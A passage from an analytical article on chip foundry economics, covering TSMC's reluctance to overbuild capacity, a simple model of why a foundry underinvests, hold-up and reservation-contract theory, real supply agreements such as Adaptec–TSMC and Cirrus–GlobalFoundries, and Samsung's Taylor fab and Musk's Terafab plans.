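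TSMC's profits also depend heavily on keeping its lines full. Its finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in January that price rises over the previous few years had only just covered inflation in its costs. He credited the higher profits partly to productivity and partly to high utilisation, which he attributed to strong demand and disciplined planning. TSMC aims for a gross margin of at least 56% across good years and bad, and in the second quarter of 2026 it reached 67.7%. Holding spare capacity for customers would reduce that margin.

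TSMC also keeps its largest promises flexible. When it announced another $100 billion for Arizona, analysts asked twice for a timetable, and Wei said the schedule would depend on the market.

### Who pays for a shortage

Thompson accepts that TSMC is behaving rationally, since a glut could turn its large margins into losses and weaken its prices for years. But he objects that TSMC avoids this risk by shifting it to the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, which forgo the revenue they would have earned with more chips. This loss is easy to overlook because missed sales don't bankrupt anyone, but Thompson thinks it could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

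In his view, pleading with TSMC won't help, because it means asking the company to accept a risk it has already refused. TSMC would build more if it feared losing business to Samsung or Intel, so he thinks its customers should spend whatever it takes to make one of them a real alternative, even though trying a second foundry is slow and risky for any single customer.

His evidence for the lost revenue is a series of statements by executives at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta that demand exceeded supply. The executives had a motive to say so because they were defending enormous budgets, but TSMC's account matches theirs. Wei said in January that the cloud companies had told him TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck, and in July he called the gap between demand and supply "very big".

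Stratechery's claim that TSMC was limiting its investment more than ever is now less convincing. When Thompson wrote in January 2026, TSMC planned to raise its spending by about 32%, but the July budget implies a rise of about 52%. His point about competition looks stronger, since Wei told investors in October that TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others.

TSMC could now survive a large fall in sales, which weakens the obvious reply to Thompson that a glut would ruin the foundry, while a shortage only makes its customers less rich. In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC had revenue of $46.7 billion and an operating margin of 58.7%, which implies costs of about $77 billion a year. If sales fell by 40% and costs stayed the same, it would still make an operating profit of about $35 billion a year. It also had $126 billion in cash and securities.

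The danger grows if the fall comes after three more years of spending at the 2026 rate. Assuming the same split between equipment and buildings as in the $28 billion fab, that spending would add about $32 billion a year in depreciation and leave a profit of only about $3 billion. Profit could be higher than this, because TSMC would by then have finished writing off many older machines and idle lines use fewer materials. It could also be lower, because the estimate assumes that prices hold steady. On these numbers, Wei's "big disaster" is plausible if TSMC builds for several years of boom and the boom then ends, but one bad year would not cause it. A smaller foundry could withstand much less overbuilding.

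### A model of the gap

A standard model of a firm that must choose its capacity before it knows demand shows why the foundry stops short. Let K be the capacity it builds, c the cost of each wafer of capacity, and m what the foundry earns on each wafer sold, before paying for capacity. F(K) is the probability that demand is no greater than K. The last wafer of capacity costs c for certain, but it earns m only if demand is high enough to use it, which has a probability of 1 − F(K). The foundry adds capacity until the cost equals the expected earnings:

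m × (1 − F(K)) = c, so F(K) = (m − c) / m

The customer also earns a margin, v, on every wafer it receives. A single company that owned both businesses would count that margin too, and would build until

F(K) = (m + v − c) / (m + v)

This gives a larger K whenever v is above zero. The foundry stops building because it would gain nothing more itself, not because it has misjudged the market. Most of the gain from further capacity would go to the customer.

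Suppose monthly demand is equally likely to fall anywhere from 50,000 to 150,000 wafers. Capacity costs $8,000 a wafer, close to the depreciation per wafer in a $28 billion fab running at full capacity. The foundry earns $16,000 a wafer and the customer $64,000. The foundry's rule gives F(K) = 0.5, so it builds capacity for 100,000 wafers a month. The joint rule gives F(K) = 0.9, or 140,000 wafers a month, which is 40% more.

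The foundry would lose money on the other 40,000 wafers of monthly capacity. On average it would sell only 12,000 of them, earning $192 million a month against a cost of $320 million. The customer would make $768 million from the same 12,000 wafers, so it could easily cover the foundry's loss. At 140,000, the last wafer of capacity has a 10% chance of earning the foundry $16,000, so its expected earnings are $1,600, which is $6,400 less than its cost. If the customer pays a $6,400 fee for each of the 40,000 added wafers, whether or not it needs them, the foundry has a reason to build all the added capacity.

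| Monthly averages | 100,000 wafers | 140,000, no fee | 140,000, with fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that demand exceeds capacity | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Wafers sold | 87,500 | 99,500 | 99,500 |
| Utilisation | 88% | 71% | 71% |
| Foundry's profit | $600 million | $472 million | $728 million |
| Customer's profit | $5,600 million | $6,368 million | $6,112 million |

The fee totals $256 million a month. It leaves the customer $512 million better off and the foundry $128 million better off than with a capacity of 100,000 wafers. The capacity that is best for the two together is only 71% used on average, which a foundry's shareholders might well call overbuilding.

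Higher wafer prices would also narrow the gap. If the foundry charged $24,000 more per wafer, it and the customer would each earn $40,000, and the foundry would build 130,000 wafers of capacity without any fee. TSMC has not raised prices that much. Wei said in July that he did not want to squeeze customers out of the market with sudden four- or fivefold increases, though he admitted he was jealous of a memory maker's 86% gross margin. Lower prices help keep customers loyal, but in the model they also lead to fewer fabs.

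The model simplifies in several ways. It covers a single period, whereas a real fab lasts for years and can fill up later. It has one foundry and one customer, so no rival can take the business and nobody else can use an idle line. Prices stay fixed even in a glut. Both sides know the odds and neither is averse to risk, whereas a risk-averse foundry would build fewer than 100,000. The customer's $64,000 also depends on getting enough memory, packaging and electricity to use the chips. Part of a chip designer's margin may come from scarcity, in which case extra capacity is worth less to it if its rivals can buy some.

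### The hold-up problem

The fee solves the problem only if the customer honors the agreement after the foundry has spent the money. Before construction, the foundry can turn down a poor offer, but afterwards it owns a fab that it cannot return, and the customer can try to renegotiate the price. Economists call this the hold-up problem. The classic account is Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian's *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978).

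Suppose a foundry builds a fab for one buyer, who agrees to a price that earns the foundry $16,000 a wafer above running costs. After the fab is built, the buyer offers a lower price that would earn the foundry only $5,000. If nobody else wants the wafers, the foundry is better off accepting than leaving the line idle, even though $5,000 doesn't cover the $8,000 a wafer it spent on capacity. If another customer would pay enough to earn the foundry $10,000, the first buyer cannot push it below that, and only $6,000 a wafer is at risk. Klein, Crawford and Alchian call this amount the appropriable quasi-rent. For a fab that makes 50,000 wafers a month, it comes to $3.6 billion a year.

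A foundry that expects such treatment will build less in the first place, or ask for money before it starts.

A fab faces this problem even though a 3nm line can make AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), Oliver Williamson used the term "dedicated assets" for general-purpose plant that a supplier adds only because it expects to sell a large volume to one customer. If that customer leaves, the supplier has more capacity than the rest of the market can absorb. New customers cannot fill a leading-edge fab quickly either. Wei estimates that a designer needs two or three years to learn to use an advanced process fully, and another one or two to bring an approved product into volume production.

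The foundry's exposure depends on the state of the market. In 2026, other customers would have taken any wafers that a large buyer gave up, so threatening to leave would have given the buyer little leverage. In a slump, the foundry would struggle to sell those wafers to others, so the buyer would have more leverage at the time it most wanted to renegotiate.

In a shortage, the buyer is vulnerable because its design works on only one foundry's process. The buyer was also the vulnerable party in Klein, Crawford and Alchian's best-known example, in which General Motors agreed in 1919 to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years. They argue that Fisher took advantage of the deal when demand surged. Ronald Coase later disputed that history, but the example still shows why these contracts are hard to draft. A clause that protects the supplier's investment can also give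 the supplier power over the buyer.

### Paying to be believed

*Contracting to Assure Supply* (2001), by Gérard Cachon and Martin Lariviere, models a problem much like Wei's trouble with forecasts. A manufacturer knows more about its own demand than the supplier that must build capacity for it. The manufacturer gains by exaggerating that demand, because the supplier pays for any unused capacity. The supplier knows this and discounts the forecast, so even an honest manufacturer can end up with too little capacity. A manufacturer that expects strong demand can make its forecast credible by committing to buy a fixed volume, or by accepting other terms that would be too expensive for a manufacturer that expects weak demand.

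Cachon and Lariviere also found that the outcome depends on whether the customer can enforce the supplier's promise. Under "forced compliance", the supplier must build enough to fill the largest order that the contract allows. Under "voluntary compliance", it can sign the contract and still choose its own capacity. If the foundry received the $256 million a month for only a promise of capacity, it would profit most by still building 100,000 wafers of capacity and keeping the money. The customer therefore has to tie the $6,400 fee to capacity that it can verify, or attach a penalty to any shortfall.

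Customers exaggerate more when they compete for the same wafers. Cachon and Lariviere's earlier *Capacity Choice and Allocation* (1999) shows that buyers order more than they want under many ways of sharing out scarce capacity, because larger orders get them a bigger share. If TSMC's customers do the same, the shortage is smaller than it appears from their requests, which would justify some of Wei's caution. A foundry that built everything its customers asked for could lose part of that demand as soon as supply caught up.

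The model closest to the chip industry's practice appears in *Managing High-Tech Capacity Expansion via Reservation Contracts* (2005), by Murat Erkoc and S. David Wu. The buyer pays a fee in advance to reserve capacity, and the supplier deducts some or all of it from the price of later orders. The supplier would expand somewhat without the fee, but the fee can persuade it to expand further. The arrangement becomes less attractive to the supplier as the buyer's profit margin falls. Erkoc and Wu also design two contracts that raise capacity to the level that maximizes the two firms' combined profit, and adapt them for a supplier that might not comply.

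These results are theoretical and do not show how large a fee a foundry should charge for a particular fab. They suggest that reservation fees suit AI chips well if, as in the example above, the customer earns far more from each wafer than the capacity costs. A fully deductible fee should also deter few customers who believe their own forecasts, since they get the money back when they order. A foundry has good reason to doubt the forecast of a customer that asks for a lot of capacity but will not pay for any of it in advance.

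## What kinds of contract secure capacity for one customer?

A chip designer can secure capacity through arrangements ranging from a non-binding forecast to its own fab. The more it commits, the more of the risk of idle machines it takes over from the foundry. The table orders the main arrangements by size of commitment and gives typical terms, though one contract often combines several arrangements.

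| Arrangement | Who pays for the fab | Who bears weak demand | Who decides what it makes | How each side can exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast and purchase order | Foundry | Foundry | Foundry, by choosing which orders to accept | Customer stops ordering; foundry declines new orders |
| Refundable deposit | Foundry | Mostly the foundry | Customer, within its reserved volume | Customer gives up the deposit; foundry returns it |
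| Prepayment | Foundry, with some of the customer's cash | Both | Customer, within its reserved volume | Customer loses any unused balance; foundry refunds it |
| Take-or-pay agreement | Foundry | Customer, up to the shortfall payment | Customer, within its reserved volume | Only for breach or another event the contract lists |
| Dedicated line | Foundry, sometimes with a subsidy | Depends on the minimum purchase | Customer, within what the line can make | Same as for take-or-pay |
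| Customer-funded equipment | Customer pays for some machines | Both | Customer has first claim on those machines | Foundry repays what it still owes |
| Joint venture | The partners, often with a subsidy | The partners | Usually the majority owner | A partner sells its stake, if the others agree |
| Customer-owned fab | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer sells or closes the fab |

### Forecasts, orders and deposits

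An ordinary purchase order commits a customer to very little. Cirrus Logic, which designs audio chips for phones, generally does not promise its foundries a particular volume, according to *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note in its annual accounts. If it cancels an order, any fee generally depends on whether the foundry has started processing the wafers and how far along they are.

A foundry can also make part of a customer's forecast binding. Chip companies rarely publish such terms, but a redacted version of Adaptec and TSMC's *Option Agreement I* (1995) is public. Adaptec, which designed chips that connect computers to disk drives, agreed to send TSMC a six-month forecast every month and to buy everything it forecast for the first twelve weeks. A simple wafer spends about twelve weeks in a fab, so the rule protected TSMC against cancellations of work in progress. The commitment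 was far too short to help TSMC decide whether to build a fab.

For longer reservations, TSMC mainly used "guarantee deposits" until 2021. Mayersen's *TSMC has received $4 billion from clients to reserve future manufacturing capacity* describes these as one-time payments that TSMC refunded when the customer finalised its order. A customer that ordered as planned lost only the interest it could have earned on the deposit.

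### Prepayments

During the chip shortage of 2021, TSMC took advance payments on a much larger scale. By the end of September, it had received NT$106 billion, or about $3.8 billion, which it could keep only if it met the terms agreed with each customer. According to *TSMC Wants To Make Intel Dependent On External Manufacturing* (Patel, 2021), $580 million of this was for capacity within the next 12 months and $3.24 billion, or about 85%, was for capacity after that.

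TSMC did not name the customers. Mayersen guessed that Apple was the largest, with AMD close behind, but Patel reports that Apple made no prepayments to TSMC and that AMD and MediaTek, a designer of phone chips, made almost none. Patel's account is more convincing because it explains the evidence for Mayersen's guess, which was AMD's disclosure of $355 million in prepayments that year. Most of that money went on substrates, the bases of chip packages.

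According to Patel, TSMC knew Apple's plans so well that it built the capacity Apple asked for without a prepayment, and apparently let Apple shift orders within the year without charge. Apple had earned TSMC's confidence by buying its newest wafers year after year. Nvidia had been switching between TSMC and Samsung to get better prices, so it had to prepay billions.

Prepayments cover only a small part of TSMC's capital spending, which was about $30 billion in 2021, eight times what its customers had advanced. In June 2026, it held NT$234 billion in customer prepayments (Faisal, 2026, *TSMC Says AI Chip Orders Haven't Budged*). That is roughly $7–8 billion, or about an eighth of its capital budget for the year. TSMC could have built its fabs without this money, so the payments are probably more useful to it as evidence that customers will order than as funding.

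In November 2026, the Chinese technology site Kuai Keji reported that TSMC had begun to set a credit limit for each customer, based on its balance sheet, payment record and business outlook. Customers would have to pay cash for any part of an order above the limit, and some might have to prepay to hold the capacity TSMC had allotted them. The site cited industry sources, and TSMC has not confirmed the report. According to TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026), the same sources said TSMC also considers a customer's progress in building its data centres. That claim is easier to believe, since TSMC is known to check on data centre construction.

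Faisal writes that the reported limits would most affect designers of custom AI chips, several of which rely on convertible bonds, share sales and bank loans. The limits address the risk that a customer will run out of money before it pays for its wafers, which can happen even if it honestly expected to need every wafer it ordered.

### Take-or-pay agreements

A take-or-pay agreement requires the customer to pay for an agreed volume even if it does not take delivery. Cirrus signed one with GlobalFoundries in July 2021, covering 2022 to 2026. GlobalFoundries has to supply a set number of wafers each quarter, and Cirrus has to buy them or make shortfall payments.

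Cirrus also paid a nonrefundable $60 million reservation fee and prepaid $195 million for wafers. GlobalFoundries credits the prepayment against part of the price of each wafer, but only started doing so in mid-2023, so the prepayment was also an interest-free loan to GlobalFoundries. By late March 2026, Cirrus had used all but $14.7 million of the credit and still had to buy about $180 million of wafers.

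The simplest kind of shortfall payment is

payment = s × P × (minimum volume − volume taken)

where P is the price of a wafer and s is the share of that price that the customer owes on each wafer it fails to take. Suppose a customer reserves 10,000 wafers a quarter at $20,000 each and may take 10% fewer without penalty. Demand falls and it takes only 6,000, which is 3,000 below the minimum.

If each wafer costs the foundry $4,000 to make, excluding the cost of the fab, the foundry loses $16,000 on each missing wafer. A payment of 80% of the price, or $48 million, would fully compensate it for the 3,000 wafers. A payment of 40%, or $24 million, would cover the cost of the idle capacity, at about $8,000 a wafer, but not the foundry's lost profit.

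Adaptec agreed to buy a fixed volume of wafers each year, but if it fell short, TSMC's only remedy was to keep the deposit on the wafers it didn't buy. In effect, Adaptec had bought an option, and the most it could lose was what it had already paid. A shortfall payment, by contrast, can be much larger than the customer's deposit.

Long agreements also help foundries justify expansion. In August 2022, Qualcomm more than doubled an existing agreement with GlobalFoundries, reserving capacity through 2028 (Qualcomm, 2022). The two companies linked the deal to the expansion of GlobalFoundries' most advanced American fab.

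### Dedicated lines and customer-funded machines

In February 2023, GM (2023) announced an agreement with GlobalFoundries for a "dedicated capacity corridor" at the foundry's fab in upstate New York, exclusively for GM's chip supply.

General Motors (GM) does not design most of the chips in its cars, so GlobalFoundries uses the capacity reserved for GM to make chips for GM's suppliers. GM had previously left such arrangements to those suppliers, according to Automotive Logistics' *GM secures dedicated supply of semiconductors from GlobalFoundries*. GM also planned to use fewer kinds of chip, each in larger volumes, which should make it easier to keep a reserved line busy.

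The announcement did not include a volume, price or minimum purchase. Without a minimum purchase, GlobalFoundries would bear the cost of the corridor when it sat idle, even if it was reserved for one customer. Taxpayers may also pay for part of the corridor, because in 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce proposed about $1.5 billion for GlobalFoundries and expected some of the money to help expand the facility that houses it.

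A customer can also pay for machines directly. Power Integrations, which designs chips for power supplies, paid for equipment at a Texas fab owned by the foundry X-FAB. Under their *Amendment Number Three to Wafer Supply Agreement*, X-FAB repays the cost through a discount. Contracts like this can give the customer a security interest in the machine, which is a claim on the machine if the foundry fails. They can also forbid the foundry to move the machine, lend it out or use it for the customer's competitors. These restrictions can end once the foundry has repaid the money, leaving the customer with only its ordinary supply contract.

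This works well when a foundry lacks one type of machine for one customer's process. It's less useful for a leading-edge fab, where thousands of machines work on every customer's wafers and the supply of EUV machines is limited no matter how much a customer will pay.

### Equity stakes and joint ventures

TSMC's fab in Kumamoto, Japan, is partly owned by its customers. In November 2021, TSMC and Sony, which needs processors for its camera sensors, announced that Sony would invest about $500 million for a stake of less than 20%. In February 2022, Denso, a maker of car parts, agreed to invest about $350 million for a stake of just over 10%. By then, the companies expected the fab to cost $8.6 billion, so the two customers were paying about a tenth of it. The Japanese government promised up to ¥476 billion (about $3.5 billion at the time), roughly four times what the two customers were investing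 together.

TSMC kept control of the Kumamoto venture. When it announced a second fab there in February 2024, it said it would own about 86.5% of the venture, Sony 6%, Denso 5.5% and Toyota, a new investor, 2%. Sony and Denso got a fab near their factories for a small share of its cost, but their stakes would not let them outvote TSMC on what the fab makes.

Some joint ventures also require their owners to buy capacity. TSMC owns about 39% of SSMC, a foundry in Singapore, and the Dutch chipmaker NXP owns 61%. According to TSMC's annual report for 2019, the two must together buy at least 70% of SSMC's capacity, but TSMC does not have to buy more than 28%. If TSMC buys 28%, NXP must buy at least 42%, a 40:60 split that nearly matches their ownership shares.

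TSMC took on most of the risk at WaferTech, its early American venture. For the first three years of production, it had to buy at least 85% of the fab's capacity or pay compensation, according to TSMC's *Important Contracts*. It passed some of this risk to three customers through a second agreement, which required them to buy a certain portion of the wafers.

Customers can also invest in the foundry company itself. On December 1, 2026, Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, said that some of its foundry customers were considering this, according to EconoTimes' *Intel CFO Says Foundry Clients Are Considering Equity Investments* (2026). Intel did not name them. Shilov's *Intel Foundry customers mulling equity investments, CFO reveals* (2026) reports that customers were also considering prepayments and that Intel said it did not need to raise money. If Intel does not need the money, it would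 value the investments mainly as a sign that the customers intend to stay.

Shares are a rather weak sign of that, because an investor can usually sell them. They also don't entitle the investor to wafers, so an investor who wants capacity needs a supply contract too. Intel has received about $7 billion in total from Nvidia and the Japanese investment company SoftBank, but its foundry business still runs at a loss and needs more outside orders.

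A customer that wants full control has to build its own fab, as Elon Musk plans to do with Terafab, and pay for its machines even when they sit idle.

### The clauses that matter

A contract first has to define a unit of capacity, because a complex wafer takes more machine time than a simple one. Adaptec and TSMC used a "capacity factor":

capacity factor = (masking layers + tungsten-plug layers / 2) / 13

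A simple logic process had a factor of 1. It used 13 masking layers and no tungsten plugs, which connect one layer of wiring to the next. The most complex logic process in the contract, with 21 masking layers and 3 plug layers, had a factor of 1.73, so capacity for 10,000 simple wafers was enough for only about 5,800 complex ones. A customer who reserves capacity in this way and then moves to a newer process gets fewer wafers.

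A **volume band** lets the customer buy somewhat more or less than the agreed volume. Adaptec's contract with TSMC covered a base capacity and an additional "option" capacity on which Adaptec paid the deposit. TSMC had to supply both in full. Adaptec had to buy all of the option capacity but only 90% of the base capacity in 1996, a share that fell by ten percentage points a year to 60% in 1999.

The real volumes are secret, but suppose the base was 100,000 wafers a year and the option 50,000. TSMC had to be ready to supply 150,000 every year, while Adaptec had to buy 140,000 in 1996 and only 110,000 in 1999. Adaptec's orders counted towards the base first. If it bought 90,000 wafers in 1999, the missing 20,000 would all be option wafers, and it could lose the deposit on them.

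A right to buy less in one year helps a customer much less if it has to make up the difference the next year. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs warns buyers to look for such terms in *Long-term contracting in semiconductor markets* (2026), because buyers can easily miss how they weaken the right.

Cirrus's agreement with GlobalFoundries sets wafer pricing as well as volume. A fixed price can be valuable in a shortage. TechSpot reports that foundries have told Taiwanese chip designers to expect wafer prices to rise by 10% to more than 20% in 2027. If the market price rose by 20%, a customer buying 10,000 wafers a quarter at a fixed price of $20,000 each would save $40 million a quarter.

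Adaptec had less protection. It negotiated the price of its option wafers every year, with binding arbitration if the two sides had not agreed by October. Its price could not exceed the average that TSMC charged customers with similar contracts for the same technology at the same fab, but it could still go up if TSMC raised prices generally. Adaptec could pay an independent auditor to check TSMC's books.

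**Unused capacity.** If Adaptec could not use its capacity, it had to offer that capacity to TSMC first. TSMC had 30 days to accept, and if it did, it would refund the deposit on those wafers without interest. If TSMC declined, Adaptec had two months to sell the capacity to another company that TSMC found reasonably acceptable. If Adaptec found no buyer, it lost the deposit, and TSMC could still use or sell the capacity.

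Resale is most useful when only one customer is in trouble. In a general slump, nobody wants the slots, and even in a boom the buyer needs a design ready for that foundry's process. A contract can also require the foundry to look for replacement work, as Law Insider's *Common use of Capacity Commitment Clause in Contracts* shows GlobalFoundries agreeing to do for AMD.

**Priority in a shortage.** A contract may divide scarce wafers by a formula or leave the decision to the foundry. Squire Patton Boggs says the wording matters a great deal. A foundry that must act in good faith has less freedom than one with "sole" discretion, though English law can limit even a discretionary power.

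The value of a promise of priority also depends on how many other customers have one. Spansion and TSMC's *Master Semiconductor Foundry and Technology Transfer Agreement* (2005) let Spansion, a flash memory maker, name TSMC as its only outside foundry for a product. In return, TSMC would give Spansion the same pricing and priority as its other "sole source" customers. A similar clause would give a customer little advantage at the leading edge today, because so many of TSMC's customers there depend on it alone.

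Spansion had a stronger right over where TSMC made its wafers. TSMC could not outsource their production and had to give 180 days' notice before moving it to another of its own fabs. Spansion could then stop the move by objecting on reasonable grounds within 90 days.

Many long-term contracts set a fixed payment, known as liquidated damages, for each failure to supply the agreed volume. The customer doesn't have to prove its losses, but the contract may cap the total paid. Squire Patton Boggs advises both sides to test these sums against very different market conditions, since a payment that seems adequate in normal times may be far too small in a shortage.

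Adaptec's option agreement set no such payment and excluded claims for lost profits. If TSMC broke the agreement and did not fix the breach within 120 days, Adaptec could terminate it and recover the unused part of its deposit, but that refund would do little to make up for having no chips to sell.

A change-of-control clause lets one side terminate or renegotiate the contract if the other gets a new owner. A foundry may not want a competitor to buy its customer and inherit the reserved capacity, and a customer may be equally worried about who buys the foundry. Adaptec's option agreement had no such clause. It restricted transfers of the contract to other companies, but selling shares in a company does not necessarily transfer its contracts.

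A force majeure clause excuses a party that cannot perform because of events beyond its control, such as an earthquake or a war. The clause is harder to apply when a supplier can still meet part of its obligations. After the war in the Gulf disrupted supplies in 2026, some suppliers of critical materials could serve only some of their buyers. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs asks how such a supplier should choose between customers, how hard it must look for alternatives, and whether a chipmaker that runs short as a result is excused from its obligations to its own customers. The answers depend heavily on the wording of each contract.

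Adaptec's agreement excused failures to perform caused by "governmental actions," so an export ban could have released TSMC from its duty to supply. After 120 days, the other party could terminate. Adaptec was clearly entitled to a refund of its unused deposit if TSMC broke the contract or became insolvent. Its right to a refund if it terminated after a ban was less clear, so it might have lost the deposit as well as the wafers.

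TSMC guaranteed that the deal needed no approval from Taiwan's government and promised to compensate Adaptec if that proved wrong, but it made no such promise about approval from other countries. For a designer of AI chips today, American law is the more obvious risk, so a prepayment contract should specify what happens to the money if a new rule makes delivery illegal.

### When the market turns

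In a slump, a customer with a take-or-pay contract has to choose between taking wafers it barely needs and paying for wafers it will never get. In the earlier example, with a price of $20,000 and a shortfall payment of 40%, taking a wafer costs only $12,000 more than refusing it. The customer therefore takes it if it's worth at least $12,000. More generally, it takes a wafer if

value of the wafer ≥ (1 − s) × P

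At 80%, the threshold falls to $4,000, which is also what the foundry spends on making the wafer. The line then stands idle only if its wafers are worth less than they cost to make. If the shortfall payment is lower, the customer turns down some wafers that are worth making, and if it is higher, the customer takes some that are worth less than they cost.

The foundry, for its part, may have to keep selling at the agreed price after the market price rises, and if the market falls, it has to collect from a customer whose business has just shrunk. Cash in hand is safer for the foundry than a promise to pay, which may explain why TSMC would ask financially weaker customers for prepayments. A customer that prepays takes the risk that the foundry will fail while holding its money.

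The downturn of 2022 and 2023 tested contracts that companies had signed during the shortage. Skyworks, which designs radio chips for phones, had paid deposits and prepayments to reserve capacity at foundries and agreed to minimum purchases. In its 2023 financial year, it wrote off $47.5 million of this because demand had fallen, according to its *Commitments and Contingencies* (2025). Customers that could no longer use the capacity could evidently lose even a refundable deposit.

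Companies have also changed or ended such agreements. In February 2025, Cirrus and GlobalFoundries amended theirs to specify how many of the remaining wafers Cirrus would take each quarter. Qorvo, a competitor of Skyworks, has reported accounting adjustments for a terminated capacity reservation agreement.

Skyworks tells investors that it has usually tried to negotiate new terms when cancelling a purchase would cost it money, so its purchase commitments on any given date may be a poor guide to what it will eventually pay. A foundry that plans a fab around such commitments therefore can't be sure how much it will receive. It can insist on full payment, but it may then lose the customer's next design, which would hurt most in a slump.

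## Has any AI chip buyer obtained a fab of its own?

In August 2012, Bloomberg reported that TSMC had rejected offers from Apple and Qualcomm, each worth more than $1 billion, to set aside production for their chips alone. They wanted phone processors, but buyers of AI chips have since sought similar arrangements. Two of the most ambitious attempts are in Texas and involve Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX. Samsung is about to open a fab in Taylor that Musk has called dedicated to a Tesla chip, while Tesla and SpaceX are planning their own complex, Terafab. By early December 2026, neither project had given its buyer ownership of a working fab.

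### TSMC's refusals in 2012

TSMC's finance chief, Lora Ho, said the company wanted to keep control of its plants, did not want to sell part of itself and did not need the cash, according to MacTech's *TSMC turns down investment bids by Apple Qualcomm* (2012). She also worried about what TSMC would do with a dedicated fab once the customer's product had moved to a newer process. AppleInsider's *Apple bid for exclusive TSMC chip supply access denied, report says* quotes her as saying, "We would like to keep the flexibility."

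A month earlier, Morris Chang, who then led TSMC, had told investors that some customers were getting so big that it "makes complete sense to dedicate a whole fab to just one customer" (Manners, 2012, *TSMC Ponders One-Customer Fabs*). HotHardware's *TSMC Reportedly Rejects $1B Offers From Qualcomm, Apple* reconciles the two statements by explaining that TSMC might fill a fab with one customer's chips but would not give up the right to decide how the fab was used later.

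The offers may also have been too small. HotHardware thought TSMC would want at least $2 billion. If fab costs were following Rock's law towards $14 billion in 2015, a leading-edge fab cost about $8 billion in 2012, so $1 billion would have paid for an eighth of one. But the size of the offers probably wasn't the whole problem, since TSMC later accepted a similar share of the cost of its Kumamoto fab from Sony and Denso, in a venture that TSMC controlled.

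Apple got its chips from TSMC anyway, without a fab in its name.

### Samsung's fab in Taylor

Samsung had the opposite problem in Taylor, where it had a fab but almost nobody to use it. It began construction in 2022 and hoped to open the fab in the second half of 2024, according to Free Press Journal's *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (2026). In 2024, it postponed delivery of machines from ASML because demand was weak. The site still had virtually no customers in July 2025, according to an analyst cited in Gülen's *Samsung Foundry reportedly finalizes xAI deal for Taylor AI chips* (2025).

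On July 28, 2025, Samsung told its regulator that it had signed a contract to make chips for "a global tech company". The contract is worth 22.76 trillion won, or about $16.5 billion, and runs from July 24, 2025 to the end of 2033. Samsung withheld the customer's name and the detailed terms, citing confidentiality, according to The Korea Times and Kyunghyang Shinmun.

Musk then identified the customer as Tesla, writing on X that the new Texas fab "will be dedicated to making Tesla's next-generation AI6 chip", a processor for self-driving cars. Samsung has confirmed a large, long-term contract, but the description of the fab as "dedicated" comes from Musk. Samsung's published contract details include no minimum purchase and no promise to keep other customers out of the fab.

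The size of the contract suggests that Tesla will not fill the fab. Suppose Samsung makes AI6 from mid-2027 to the end of 2033, a period of 78 months, and charges $30,000 a wafer, which is what IBS expected a 2nm wafer to cost. Then

$16.5 billion / $30,000 = 550,000 wafers, or about 7,000 a month

Samsung's original plan for Taylor included $11 billion of machinery. At IBS's equipment costs, that would equip a 2nm fab to make about 25,000 to 28,000 wafers a month, so Tesla's order would use a little over a quarter of the fab's capacity. If Samsung charges only $20,000 a wafer, the share rises to about 40%. These figures are rough because Samsung may have changed its equipment plans since 2021 and Tesla may buy more than the announced amount.

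Samsung also needs more revenue than Tesla has promised. It will write off the fab's machines over five years, starting when it delivers the first chips to customers, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Sets Taylor Fab 1 Start by End of 2026* (2026). On $11 billion of machines, that comes to $2.2 billion a year. Tesla's contract would bring in about $2.5 billion a year on average over the same 78 months, which also has to cover materials, electricity and staff. Samsung bears the cost of the machines in its own accounts, which shows that it owns them.

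Samsung has since found other customers. In December 2025, Gülen reported that it had a contract with xAI, Musk's AI company, and had ordered three EUV machines for Taylor at about $200 million each. Samsung will also make chips for SpaceX in Texas, according to *Samsung Electronics to make chips for Musk's SpaceX in Texas* (Farooqui, 2026). SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so the two are now one company, though Tesla remains separate.

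Taylor's customers outside Musk's companies are less certain. EconoTimes reports that by December 2026 Samsung had assigned all of the first Taylor fab's planned capacity and was discussing further 2nm orders with AMD. According to *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* (Liang, 2026), Broadcom might also order 2nm chips, depending on how well Taylor performs. OpenAI has announced that it is producing chips jointly with Samsung (Hsiao, 2026, *OpenAI's deeper Samsung tie-up lands on a foundry*), but a deal with Samsung's foundry business need not involve Taylor.

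Plans for Tesla's own chips have also changed. When Musk announced the deal, TSMC was due to make AI5, the chip before AI6, according to *Samsung Lands $17B Foundry Deal* (TrendForce, 2025). Samsung now makes a version too. In July 2026, a Samsung engineer posted that the company had finished its AI5 design and would manufacture the chip at Taylor on its 2nm process, according to *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (Nam, 2026). The engineer deleted the post after news outlets reported it.

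Musk said that the Samsung and TSMC versions would differ slightly because the two companies "translate designs to physical form differently". Tesla has therefore paid for two physical designs, the expense that keeps most chip designers with one foundry. This gives it a second supplier if the Taylor fab is late, which a dedicated fab alone would not provide.

Samsung's Taylor fab was not yet in commercial production in early December. The Free Press Journal reported that trial runs could begin in mid or late December, though Samsung had not confirmed a date. EconoTimes puts full-scale production in early 2027, but AI6 is not due until the second half of that year. TrendForce reported that Samsung's 2nm yield was between 30% and 40% in mid-2025, and Nam reports that the market believed it had passed 60% by mid-2026. Samsung plans to start mass production at a second Taylor fab in 2030.

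### What Terafab is supposed to cost

Musk presented Terafab in March 2026 as a joint venture of Tesla, SpaceX and xAI that would make, package and test processors and memory on one site. It would supply chips for Tesla's cars and robots and for data centres that SpaceX wants to put in orbit. The target is to produce enough AI chips each year to use a terawatt of power.

The published costs cover very different amounts of building.

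| Date in 2026 | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| April | $20–25 billion | The project, as first described |
| April | About $5 trillion | Everything needed to reach a terawatt a year, according to Bernstein Research |
| May | At least $55 billion | SpaceX's estimate for the initial phases |
| May | Up to $119 billion | SpaceX's estimate if it completes further phases |
| August | $16.8 billion | The announced first phase |

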